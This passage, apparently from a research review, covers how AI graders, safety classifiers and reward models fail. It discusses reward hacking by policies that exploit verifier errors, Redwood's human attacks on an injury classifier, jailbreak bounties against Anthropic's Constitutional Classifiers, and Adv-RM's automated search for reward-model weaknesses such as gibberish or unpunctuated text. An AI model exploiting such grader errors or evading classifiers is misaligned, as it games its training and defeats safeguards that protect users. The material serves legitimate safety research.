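The 1,325,293 answers came from 53 language models working through public question sets in mathematics, science, general knowledge and reasoning. If an expert needed three minutes per answer, reading them all would take about 32 years of full-time work. Liu and colleagues narrowed them down in three stages:

1. Three sizes of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) each gave a direct verdict. On some mathematics questions, a rule-based checker called Math-Verify voted too. If all the votes agreed, the researchers considered the answer easy and dropped it.
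2. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the remaining answers under several different prompts, writing out its reasoning each time. If its verdicts agreed, the answer went into the training pool with that verdict as its label.
3. People judged the answers still in dispute, after programs had removed duplicates, proofs and open-ended questions.

The researchers then removed some of the similar wrong answers, which left 2,817 answers for VerifierBench. Of these, 1,092 are correct, 1,526 are incorrect and 199 are "invalid", a label for items too broken to grade.

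Disagreement between judges is a good guide to what people should read because two opposite verdicts on one answer can't both be right. *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (Ballon, Algaba et al., 2026) compared two judges on GPT-5's answers to 4,181 competition problems. The judges disagreed on 338 answers, and two mathematicians read 100 of those. Fourteen involved a faulty question or reference answer. In the others, the older judge, Omni-Judge, was wrong 96.4% of the time. A random sample of 100 answers would have included only about eight disagreements.

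Most of the disputed answers in Liu and colleagues' data were wrong, which suggests that language-model judges tend to accept wrong answers more often than they reject correct ones. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, found the same tendency. Its three best judges made 60–65% of their errors by accepting wrong answers.

### Errors that all the judges share

If every judge makes the same mistake, there is no disagreement and nobody reads the answer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often this happens when nine language models from seven families decide how one sentence relates to another. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

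n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and their unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. People often disagree about these sentences too, so unanimous verdicts on mathematics answers are probably more reliable than that.

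The first stage of Liu and colleagues' filter used three models from one family. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of judges that check product data, found that judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. At those values, three judges from one family are equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges and three from different families to about 1.8, so mixing families would have helped only a little.

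If the three models agreed on a million answers and were wrong on 1% of them, 10,000 errors would go unread, twice the number of answers the experts checked in total. The researchers dropped those answers, so the mistakes never became training labels. The second stage is riskier because DeepSeek-V3's unanimous verdicts did become labels. If DeepSeek-V3 accepts some kind of wrong answer under every prompt, CompassVerifier learns from the training pool to accept it too.

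Comparing prompts is best at finding unstable verdicts, but a policy can exploit stable errors most reliably. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) makes this point about automatic tests of programs, which accept the same wrong program every time a policy submits it. Egashira and colleagues also found that consistent errors did far more damage than random ones in their experiments.

Strong judges from different developers may share fewer mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on average in research tasks and 20.6% in coding tasks. Disagreement between such judges would reveal most of their errors.

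Reading some of the unanimous verdicts as well is a direct way to look for shared errors. In *Semantic Atoms for Scalable Text Analysis in Data Analytics* (2026), people checked six high-confidence verdicts along with 33 doubtful ones, and the judge matched the human majority on five of the six. Six verdicts are too few to estimate an error rate. If a random sample of 300 contained no errors, the rate would probably be below 1%, and reading the sample would add only 6% to the work of reading 5,000.

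### From written reasons to training examples

The experts recorded a label and a reason for each judgment. When a model had judged wrongly, the reason might be that it misunderstood what the task required, missed a key detail in the question or applied a different standard of strictness.

Liu and colleagues clustered these reasons by similarity and treated each cluster as an error type. They then had DeepSeek-V3 write 34 templates covering the types. Each template describes the question (its subject and any required content or format) and the error in the response (its type, location and severity). DeepSeek-V3 then used the templates to generate new questions, reference answers and responses.

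One type of error is accepting an equivalent formula when the task was to simplify. Suppose a question asks for the simplest form of (x² − 9)/(x − 3), where x is not 3, and the reference answer is x + 3. The response (x + 3)(x − 3)/(x − 3) has the same value for every permitted x, so an algebra program would find the two equal, and a language model that checks only for equivalence would accept the response. The right label is "incorrect" because the response isn't in simplest form. The template would record that the question requires the simplest form and that the answer is equivalent but unsimplified. DeepSeek-V3 could then write similar examples with trigonometric expressions or logical formulas.

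If a verifier makes this mistake, a policy could earn the reward on every simplification problem by copying the expression from the question.

Another error type has the opposite label. The response looks very different from a complicated reference formula but is equivalent to it, and is correct because the question doesn't ask for simplification. With both types in the training data, the verifier has to consider both the question and whether the formulas are equivalent.

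### Correct answers in unusual forms

Rule-based verifiers often reject answers equivalent to the reference, and language models sometimes do too. *SLMJury* found that even its best judges occasionally rejected correct competition answers in uncommon notation. Liu and colleagues therefore also made synthetic correct answers. They put each reference answer into a standard form and had DeepSeek-V3 write one to three equivalents, such as a rearranged expression, a fraction or a precise decimal. A computer algebra program checked every variant, and experts reviewed some.

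The program can confirm that two expressions are equal, but not that both answer the question. If a problem asks for a simplified expression, an unsimplified variant would still pass, and training on it would contradict the template above. The researchers required variants to be equivalent in the context of the problem, but only expert review could reliably catch violations. The check also limits how unusual the variants can be, since the program must be able to prove them equal.

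The complete training set had three parts:

| Part | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Base data, with labels from DeepSeek-V3's unanimous verdicts | 54,420 | 56.2% |
| Examples made from the error templates | 24,294 | 25.1% |
| Formula variants | 18,118 | 18.7% |

The researchers also varied the wording of the grading prompts and removed parts of the reasoning from some long responses while keeping the original label. These shortened responses teach the verifier that missing reasoning doesn't matter if the final answer is right. Master-RM was trained in almost the opposite way, with solutions that were cut short labeled as wrong.

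### A third label for broken answers

Some responses stop mid-word, repeat the same text or refuse to answer. Liu and colleagues label these "invalid" instead of "incorrect", partly because they consider them especially prone to reward hacking. The extra label wouldn't change what the policy learned in their own training runs, because only correct answers earned a reward, but it could help developers monitor a run. For example, solutions broke off early in Li and colleagues' runs with General-Verifier, and a sudden rise in invalid answers would have been a warning.

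On VerifierBench with all three labels, the 7-billion-parameter CompassVerifier had an average F1 of 83.4%, compared with 67.8% for GPT-4.1 and 60.9% for DeepSeek-V3. The average weights each label equally, so the rare "invalid" label counts as much as each of the other two.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the general-purpose models. The experts also labeled items "invalid" when the question or reference answer was faulty, but the test prompt barred the models from questioning either. A model that followed the prompt would get those items wrong, while CompassVerifier could have learned how the experts used the label from its training data.

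### How much the error types added

The next results count invalid answers as incorrect. A different group of researchers created VerifyBench-Hard, which Zhao and colleagues also used to test Master-RM.

| Verifier | VerifierBench accuracy | VerifierBench F1 | VerifyBench-Hard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.9% | 42.1% | 65.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.8% | 42.2% | 78.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.1% | 70.3% | 81.8% |
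| xVerify-8B | 80.8% | 70.4% | 83.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.1% | 69.8% | not reported |
| CompassVerifier-3B | 85.0% | 80.4% | 87.4% |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 87.5% | 83.4% | 88.1% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 90.8% | 87.7% | 89.7% |

VerifierBench favours CompassVerifier in two ways. The benchmark consists of answers on which the Qwen2.5 models and DeepSeek-V3 had failed to agree, so those models were bound to do badly. The error types used to train CompassVerifier also came from experts' notes on the same pool of disputed answers, so the training and test sets share kinds of error, though no answers. The result is therefore closer to ACTA's test on familiar guessing strategies than to its test on a strategy left out of training. CompassVerifier also leads by several points on VerifyBench-Hard, which is better evidence.

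Liu and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model without some of the ingredients and tested each version on VerifierBench.

| Training data | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base data only | 84.0% | 79.8% |
| Base data and error templates | 86.4% | 82.0% |
| Base data and formula variants | 86.7% | 82.8% |
| All three | 87.5% | 83.4% |

As with Master-RM, most of the improvement over the untrained Qwen2.5-7B came from the base data, which needed no human labels. The templates, which depended on the experts' reading, raised accuracy by 2.4 points on their own but by only 0.8 points, or roughly two dozen of the 2,817 test answers, when added to the formula variants. The templates and variants probably overlap, since many of the error types concern equivalent formulas. Some of the gain may also come from having more training data, because no version received the same number of extra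 ordinary examples.

An average over all errors could hide a large improvement on a few types. A more useful test would be to leave one error type out of the templates and measure the verifier on it, as Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues did with guessing strategies.

### Training a policy with CompassVerifier

Liu and colleagues then used several verifiers to train a policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, on mathematics problems. The last three columns give the policy's average scores over 32 attempts.

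| Verifier used in training | Verifier's accuracy on VerifierBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 2.7 | 1.8 | 34.1 |
| Math-Verify (rules) | not reported | 8.9 | 7.2 | 63.1 |
| Tencent's 7B verifier | 78.5% | 17.4 | 16.2 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.8% | 19.6 | 15.4 | 81.6 |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 87.5% | 21.2 | 17.3 | 82.2 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 90.8% | 21.2 | 17.2 | 83.3 |

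All the language models were much better than rules, though the researchers had removed problems with whole-number answers, which are the easiest for rules to check. The differences among the language models are small. CompassVerifier-7B was almost 24 points more accurate than Qwen2.5-32B on VerifierBench, but the policy trained with it scored only 0.6 to 1.9 points higher. The AIME has 30 problems per year, so 1.6 points is about half a problem. With one reported result per verifier, much of that difference could be luck.

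This makes sense if disputed answers are rare in ordinary training. A verifier can get many of them wrong and still reward most answers correctly, unless the policy finds a verifier error it can exploit repeatedly. These runs show no sign of this, but they didn't include the empty phrases and gibberish that other researchers have used to test verifiers.

### What reading finds and what it costs

Generated nonsense is always wrong, so it can only reveal false positives. Reading judgments also reveals false negatives and faults in the test itself. In 11 of the 100 disagreements that Ballon and colleagues examined, the reference answer was wrong or incomplete. In one of these, GPT-5 had found a more general solution than the reference, but the newer judge rejected it because its instructions were to trust the reference.

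Anthropic describes a case in which such faults badly distorted a score. Its model Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce published research. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some tasks were ambiguous and that others were impossible to reproduce exactly. After the team fixed these problems and gave the model less restrictive tools, the score rose to 95%. Because the tools also changed, the fixes to the grader and tasks can't account for the whole increase.

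Reading is slow, though. At three minutes each, an expert would need about 250 hours, or six working weeks, to read 5,000 judgments, and hard mathematics takes longer. Anthropic warns that reviewers get tired and that different reviewers notice different things. Master-RM's 20,000 truncated solutions, by contrast, needed no human labels. Using templates, Liu and colleagues got almost five synthetic examples for each judgment the experts read.

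Reading judgments is also a poor way to find the tricks a policy invents. The 53 models were trying to answer questions, not to satisfy a particular verifier, so a lone brace would rarely appear among their answers. If one had appeared and all the first-stage judges had accepted it, the filter would have discarded it.

### How far the error types depend on the readers

Liu and colleagues' counts of the error types vary. The first version of their paper reports more than 20 categories from clustering, while the published version reports more than 40. Both versions also mention more than 30 patterns and print a list of 35. Neither reports how often two experts agreed on the reason for a failure.

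Other studies suggest that such agreement is good but far from complete. In *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026), two raters applied nine error types to 480 legal answers from language models and reached a kappa of 0.72. The error types can also change during the reading. *LinAlg-Bench* (2026), which sorted language models' mistakes in linear algebra, dropped one type as too broad and split another in two after people reviewed batches of labels.

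The names of the types matter less for training than the verdicts attached to them. If one expert calls an error "wrong format" and another calls it "not simplified", the verifier still learns to reject the answer. But some of the verdicts are conventions, and a developer with different rules would need different labels. Liu and colleagues reject a multiple-choice answer that gives the right letter followed by the text of a different option, though another examiner might accept it. They also mark a response as incorrect if it reasons at length and then declares the question unanswerable, but as invalid if it asks for more information.

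The error types also determine what the synthetic examples cover, so there is no template for an error that the experts overlooked or that was too unusual to join a cluster. Studies of other material have found different problems. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) sorted judges' errors in grading people's written mathematics and found that 31.3% involved gaps in logic that human graders penalised more heavily than the judges did. CompassVerifier looks mainly at final answers, so its error types barely cover such gaps.

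Language models could make it practical to read far more than 5,000 judgments. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) used a coding agent, Claude Code, to read an entire collection of failed AI-agent runs and propose a short list of error types. The same approach could work on verifiers' judgments, including the unanimous ones that Liu and colleagues threw away. But the model reading the judgments might make the same mistakes as the verifier, and then it would miss the errors that voting misses.

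Ballon and colleagues used models to help human readers rather than replace them. In one disputed case, the reference answer was the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) from i = 1 to n, and GPT-5 answered n(n + 1)/3, rounded up. Omni-Judge rejected GPT-5's answer because the two expressions looked different. The two mathematicians, working with a panel of five language models, proved that the expressions are equal.

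## Human attackers against a classifier of injury in stories

People can also find a grader's errors by writing answers designed to fool it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, hired contractors to fool a classifier that had to reject any story continuation in which someone was injured. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, measured how long this took the contractors. Adversarial training doubled the time, but one of the researchers could still get the classifier to accept a sentence in which a character plainly dies.

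### Why injuries in fan fiction

A language model trained on fan fiction received three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. The classifier, a small model with 304 million parameters, estimated the probability that somebody was injured in the new sentence. If the estimate was above a threshold, the language model tried again, up to 100 times.

The researchers wanted a stand-in for catastrophic behaviour that an AI system must never show. Injury suited them because people without special training can recognise it, and small models mostly can too, but no program can check for it reliably. In *17*, an interview with Filan (2022), Ziegler said that needing human judgement made the task more realistic. With an automatic checker, researchers might be tempted to rely on running it a huge number of times, which they couldn't do if a person had to make each check.

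An injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death counted, as did a sentence revealing that an earlier injury was worse than the reader would have expected. Damage to skeletons and robots did not count, according to an early project description by Redwood Research, and the labellers had to ask whether harm to vampires counted.

When the classifier accepts a sentence that describes an injury, the error is a false positive in the sense used so far. Ziegler and colleagues call it a false negative because their classifier is meant to detect injuries. Below, this error is called a missed injury, and rejecting a harmless sentence is called a false alarm.

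### A very strict threshold

To rule out a classifier that rejected everything, the researchers also measured story quality. People compared continuations from the filtered and unfiltered generators and chose the better one, with a tie counting as half a win. A score of 50% for the filtered generator meant filtering had not reduced quality. The researchers then picked the strictest threshold at which they could still be confident that the score was above 48%.

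This threshold was very strict. The final classifier rejected any sentence it gave more than a 0.18% chance of containing an injury, so it wrongly rejected 24.5% of harmless sentences. The filtered stories still scored 49.4%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss.

Quality held up because the generator could write another sentence when the filter rejected one. An examination grader can't replace a rejected answer, and one that rejected a quarter of all correct answers would be useless. Ziegler agreed with Filan that the result depends on the task, since a story can continue in many equally good ways but a game of Go offers few good moves. The average is also a poor measure of quality in fight scenes, where the filter is needed most, because Redwood Research had found that fewer than 1% of random fan fiction passages were at all likely to continue with an injury.

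### Three rounds of attack

The researchers trained the first version of the classifier on 166,210 labelled continuations, about 10% of which described an injury. Injuries are rare even in fan fiction, so they searched for likely passages with simple rules, such as "sliced" appearing near a weapon but not near food. They then collected adversarial examples in three rounds, retraining the classifier as they went.

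In the first round, contractors wrote passages on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a passage if its score was below 5% and they believed it still contained an injury. Surge AI, which supplied some of the contractors, reports in *AI Alignment Research* that the best ones had a background in creative writing, understood something about AI and were patient enough to keep trying.

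In the second round, the language model GPT-3 rewrote the passages the contractors had found, changing names and details but keeping the same events. The researchers discarded any paraphrase that the classifier already rejected and had people label the rest. This produced examples much faster, because checking a passage for an injury takes less time than inventing a passage.

In the third round, contractors rewrote a passage containing an injury, using a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score. Influence was measured by how much a slight change in a word's numerical representation changed the score. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements from another language model, sorted by how much each would lower the score. Contractors had to choose replacements that kept the injury. In one published example, the score fell from 67% to 0.2% in 23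 minutes, although it rose twice along the way after manual edits.

| Round | Training examples | Share labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided contractors | 1,492 | 46% |
| GPT-3 paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% |
| Contractors with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

Contractors were supposed to submit only passages they believed were injurious, but fewer than half of the first batch were labeled injurious. Giving every passage the same label, as was done with Master-RM's truncated solutions, would have been a serious mistake here.

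More than 100 people labelled passages, though 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. Each person's labels had to match those of Redwood's staff on ten passages, and the staff later audited some of their work. Most training examples got only one label. For the test sets, two people labelled every passage and a more trusted person settled disagreements. The two disagreed on 0.4% of ordinary passages and 10.2% of adversarial ones, so the passages that fooled the classifier were also much harder for people to judge.

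To measure the value of each round, the researchers trained four classifiers, each with one more round of data than the last. They removed an equal number of ordinary examples each time, so all four were trained on 166,210 passages. Any improvement therefore came from the kind of data, not the amount. The tests of CompassVerifier's templates lacked this control.

### Why they relied on people

Redwood Research describes a "no free lunch" problem with automatic searches for a classifier's errors. If a second model can identify inputs the classifier is likely to get wrong, the developer could use that model to improve the classifier's decisions directly. The search then finds only errors that the developer could already have avoided.

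Labeling the sentences that the classifier only just accepts does work, and it takes little effort. Suppose the classifier accepts anything it considers at least 99% safe, and its estimates are accurate. A sentence rated 99.1% safe is then nine times as likely to contain an injury the classifier missed as one rated 99.9% safe. But this method can't find errors the classifier is confident about.

Ziegler told Filan that the team had somewhat overstated its case against automatic attackers, because a program can still pick out useful passages for people to label, and those labels add new information. The team tried training a language model to write adversarial examples, without much success.

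### Ordinary failures and minutes per failure

The classifier was very reliable on ordinary inputs before anyone attacked it. Of 100,033 new continuations, 2,447 were injurious, and the original and final classifiers each missed two of them. Both of the final classifier's misses were ambiguous. One was a remark that a character hadn't looked well the last time someone saw him.

This count isn't quite the failure rate of the whole system, because the generator tries again after every rejection. If the classifier accepts only 5% of the continuations of a fight scene, the generator needs about 20 attempts to get one accepted, which gives the classifier about 20 chances to miss an injury. The researchers corrected for this by weighting each accepted continuation:

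failure rate = Σ w·c / Σ w, where w = 1/p

Here *c* is 1 if the continuation is injurious and 0 if not, and *p* is the share of continuations of the same prompt that the classifier accepts. The estimated failure rate was 3.0 per 100,000 before adversarial training (confidence interval 0 to 7.0) and 2.2 after it (0 to 5.6). The intervals were so wide, because there were few failures, that the researchers could not tell whether the training had helped.

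Finding errors by reading ordinary outputs would also be slow. The final classifier accepted about 74,000 of the test continuations. One person reading them all at ten seconds each would need about 205 hours and would find two errors. Contractors who set out to fool the classifier found errors much faster. The table gives their average time per success, in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals.

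| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) |
| After all three rounds | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) |

The tool cut the time per successful attack by 35% to 41%, and adversarial training roughly doubled it. In the main comparison of the four classifiers, contractors attacked a randomly assigned classifier each day without knowing which one it was. Other people confirmed the injuries, and the researchers divided the total time spent on each classifier by the number of successful attacks.

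Later classifiers also caught more of the passages that contractors had written to fool earlier ones. Passages that fooled the final classifier worked almost as well on its predecessors, which suggests that the training had not created these weaknesses.

### What time to failure measures

Time to failure, the time needed for a fresh attack, can distinguish one version of a classifier from the next when other measures can't. The ordinary error rate couldn't separate four classifiers that each missed two or three injuries. A stored collection of successful attacks can't show how robust the classifier they were written for is, since it fails on all of them by definition. A developer can also compare time to failure with the effort a real attacker would be willing to make. By that comparison, the improvement from 13 to 26 minutes is small, because few people who would work on an attack for 13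 minutes would give up before 26.

The measure counts every failure equally, however serious. Many of the contractors' successes were borderline, with injuries that the text only implied. This was partly because the researchers had asked contractors to lower the score while keeping an injury in the passage, which gave them no reason to make the injury blatant. The "unsure" option was also left out of the test labels by mistake, so many doubtful passages counted as injuries.

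Time to failure is also a poor measure of how varied the attacks are. Ziegler told Filan that the contractors kept reusing a handful of strategies. Once someone has a working trick, the time mostly depends on how long it takes to apply it to another passage. A classifier could resist the familiar tricks for longer and remain just as vulnerable to one that nobody has tried. Time to failure also doesn't predict how well a policy in training would do against the classifier, since a policy can submit thousands of answers while a contractor is still editing one.

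The results depended heavily on the attacker. A Redwood researcher, using the same tool as the contractors but different heuristics, took about an hour to find a passage that the classifier wrongly accepted. In it, a character's heart explodes and he dies instantly, and the sentence then turns to military planning. An hour is more than twice the contractors' average, so this attack would have made the classifier look safer on the researchers' main measure, although it exposed a much worse failure.

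The contractors' passages that fooled the later classifiers did seem somewhat milder to one researcher, who rated the severity of ten passages per classifier from 1 to 10 without knowing which classifier each had fooled. But that is one person's opinion of 40 passages, all from contractors who had missed the kind of failure that the researcher found.

Redwood Research soon acknowledged, in a note added to its announcement, that the tone had been too positive for such weak results. Ziegler told Filan that he had hoped for much higher reliability and that the definition of injury had been too broad. He would have preferred to define real failure narrowly and train on a broader definition to provide a safety margin.

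### Synthetic examples from written rules

Later safeguards still used human attackers, but language models generated most of their training data. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers at Anthropic to stop a chatbot from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They began with a "constitution" that lists permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high school chemistry, and restricted kinds, such as ways to acquire restricted chemicals.

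A language model wrote questions and answers on both sides of this line. Other programs translated and paraphrased them and rewrote them in the style of known attacks. The researchers also added ordinary harmless requests to limit false alarms. Other developers have adopted the approach. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier whose constitution specifies the harmful behaviour to block and the legitimate uses to preserve.

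Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets the chatbot to answer nearly all the forbidden questions in detail. About 183 people made serious attempts, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They submitted 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that got the chatbot to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and unlike in Redwood's set-up, each false alarm meant a user got no answer.

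A revised version of the classifiers raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. With it, the model blocked 95% of synthetic attacks, compared with 14% without classifiers. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) also reports a public trial on questions about chemical weapons, in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on attempts. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did so afterwards, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

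The first programme also exposed errors in a different grader, a language model that used a rubric of expected facts to decide whether each answer was detailed enough to count as a success. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited this grader instead of defeating the classifiers. Very long answers, for instance, gained points simply by being long.

### The successor and its one serious failure

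*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system that uses less compute. A simple classifier screens every conversation using the chatbot's internal activations, which are the numbers the chatbot computes while writing. It passes about 5.5% of conversations to a larger classifier that reads the request and the answer together, and the system combines the two classifiers' scores.

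The researchers counted a failure as high-risk if a single attack drew answers to more than five of the eight test questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. They compared four systems.

| System | Attempts | High-risk failures | Failures per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
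| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues prefer failures per attempt to discovery time, because the amount of testing varied and affects discovery time more. Discovery time can also be measured in different ways. The person who found the final system's one failure took 30 hours, but Redwood's method divides the total time spent by all attackers by the number of failures, which would give an estimated 1,736 hours.

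One failure is also too few for a firm comparison. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 failures on average, but about 12% of the time they would produce one or none. The researchers also changed the rewards and half of the questions between campaigns.

The improvement in false alarms also depends on the comparison. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals from the 2025 version's rate of 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the earlier design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, compared with 0.050% for the final system. The two intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final one.

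No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system, and nobody who attacked the two-stage version for the bounty had found one either. Experts outside the programme did find one for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools. As with Redwood's contractors and staff, the result depended on who was attacking.

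## Training a model to search for a reward model's errors

Redwood's contractors needed about 26 minutes for each successful attack on the final classifier, even with a tool to help them. In April 2025, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA and the Georgia Institute of Technology published Adv-RM, which uses a language model to search for errors instead. It trains this model, the policy, to write answers that one reward model (the target) scores highly and another (the comparison model) scores low. Adv-RM treats these answers as the target's errors and retrains the target on them, without any human labelling.

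### Rewarding the gap between two scores

Let R₁ be the target's score for an answer and R₂ the comparison model's score, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The searching policy receives this reward:

reward = R₁ − λR₂, if R₁ > T(x)

reward = R₁ − C, otherwise

T(x), the threshold for question x, is the target's average score for answers the policy wrote before its search began. The weight λ makes a low score from the comparison model count for more, and the researchers tried 8, 10 and 12. C is a penalty of 25, meant to make any answer below the threshold worth less than any answer above it.

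The table works this out for three invented answers, with λ = 10 and a threshold of 0.

| Invented answer | R₁ | R₂ | R₁ − R₂ | R₁ − 10R₂ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent throughout | 3.5 | 0.6 | 2.9 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Sensible, with gibberish in the middle | 0.8 | −2.0 | 2.8 | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| Gibberish throughout | −1.5 | −2.5 | 1.0 | 23.5 | −26.5 |

If the reward were just the difference between the two models' scores, the excellent answer would earn the most, although both models score it above average and disagree only about how good it is. With the weight added, complete gibberish earns the most instead, but the target already gives it a low score, so there is no error to find. With the threshold added as well, the policy earns the most from the answer that the target wrongly scores above average.

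Bukharin and colleagues tested each part of the reward in a simulated setting, where a large reward model's scores counted as true quality. They used that model to label preference pairs, then trained two smaller reward models, the target and the comparison model, on the same pairs in different orders. An attack succeeded if the target scored the answer above the ordinary average while its true quality was far below that average. The success rate was 93% with the full method, 16% with equal weights, and zero without the threshold.

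### Why a gap can replace a human label

Two reward models trained on the same comparisons should give similar scores to answers like those in the data. A wide gap between their scores therefore suggests that an answer lies outside the training distribution, though not necessarily that it is bad.

In the simulated setting, the researchers could compare disagreement with true quality. On ordinary answers, the correlation was −0.05, so disagreement barely predicted quality. On answers the search produced, it was −0.70, so disagreement accounted for about half of the variation in quality. The target gave similar scores to both sets. A plausible explanation is that the search makes the gap between the two models' scores much wider. When the target's score is high and the gap is very wide, the comparison model's score must be very low.

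This partly answers Redwood's "no free lunch" objection, that a developer with a model that can spot errors could simply use it to make decisions. Bukharin and colleagues tried using several reward models directly, training the policy either on their average score or on that average minus a penalty for disagreement. On real preference data, training with Adv-RM was more stable than either method. The correlation of −0.05 suggests that the penalty works poorly because most answers in training are fairly ordinary, and for them it is mainly noise.

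For CompassVerifier, Liu and colleagues used disagreement between judges to choose which answers experts should read. In Adv-RM, disagreement also determines the label, so any labeling errors it causes directly enter the training data.

### From search results to training pairs

Each round of Adv-RM has four steps:

1. Train the searching policy against the target and collect the answers it writes along the way.
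2. Keep an answer only if the target scores it above the threshold and the disagreement is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers.
3. Pair it, as the rejected answer, with an ordinary answer to the same question that the target scores above average.
4. Retrain with about 1,000 such pairs added, and search again with the new reward model as the target.

Without the filter in step 2, the share of attacks that passed the researchers' test in the simulated setting fell from 93% to 73%.

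The label in step 3 is a weaker claim than the blanket labels given to ACTA's simulated guesses and Master-RM's truncated solutions, because it marks the found answer only as worse than an ordinary one, not as wrong. An answer with no punctuation might contain all the right facts and still be worse than a properly written answer. But if the found answer is actually better, the pair trains the reward model to prefer the worse answer.

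### Three reward models with different weaknesses

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. For each one, they started the searching policy from an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters. Four people compared the resulting answers with others, 50 pairs per method, without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows how often each judge agreed that the answer the reward model scored higher was the worse one.

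| Target | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B | Weakness found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | Rewards answers that repeat the question |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | Rewards long text with gibberish in the middle |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | Rewards text without punctuation |

A small policy therefore fooled a reward model more than 40 times its size. With so few pairs, the difference between 83% and 79% could easily be due to chance.

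Simpler attacks succeeded much less often than a policy rewarded specifically for finding errors. By the human verdicts, swapping words for synonyms succeeded 13% to 20% of the time. The researchers also trained an ordinary policy against each target for three times the length that gave the best results. Its reward hacking succeeded 18% to 24% of the time. In the simulated setting, such an overtrained policy often still wrote good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting.

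Llama 405B judged only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model successful, while people judged 83% successful. A developer relying only on this judge would have concluded that most of the attacks had failed. Bukharin and colleagues warn that a language-model judge may be fooled by the same answers as the reward model. The judge and the target are both Llama models, so they might share a weakness.

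Answers that fooled one reward model rarely fooled another. Transfers involving the Skywork model had slight success, and those between the two Nemotron models had none. A developer would therefore have to repeat the search for each new reward model instead of reusing another developer's pairs.

The method itself causes some of this poor transfer. The attacks on the other two models used the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model for comparison, so the policy was trained to find answers that Nemotron scored low. It got little reward for errors that Nemotron shared with the model under attack. The results are therefore weaker evidence than they seem about how many weaknesses reward models share.

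### More training steps, at three times the cost

Bukharin and colleagues tested whether the new pairs helped in practice by training reward models with 8 billion parameters on real preference data, then training policies against them. With a conventional reward model, the policy peaked after about 80 steps and then got worse with further training. With Adv-RM, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps.

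Adv-RM hardly improved the best policy, at least in the simulated setting. Its main benefit is that a developer can train for longer before quality falls. A developer who could measure true quality at every step would stop at the peak and gain little from Adv-RM. Usually nobody can measure it that way, so a longer safe period is useful.

The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. It improved on difficult chat questions and reasoning but fell slightly on ordinary chat and safety. The researchers had used RewardBench scores to choose among versions of their reward models, so a difference this small is weak evidence of better grading. Still, the result suggests that the added pairs did not seriously harm ordinary grading.

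Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the pairs are too alike, so a reward model trained on many of them learns the quirks of one trick. This is consistent with mathematics training, where a policy that had found a successful trick used it for nearly everything. The searching policy has the same incentive to repeat itself, and its reward does not encourage variety.

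A second round of search and retraining helped, but later rounds added almost nothing. Two rounds also tripled the computing cost:

| Stage | Processor-hours | Conventional training | Adv-RM, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
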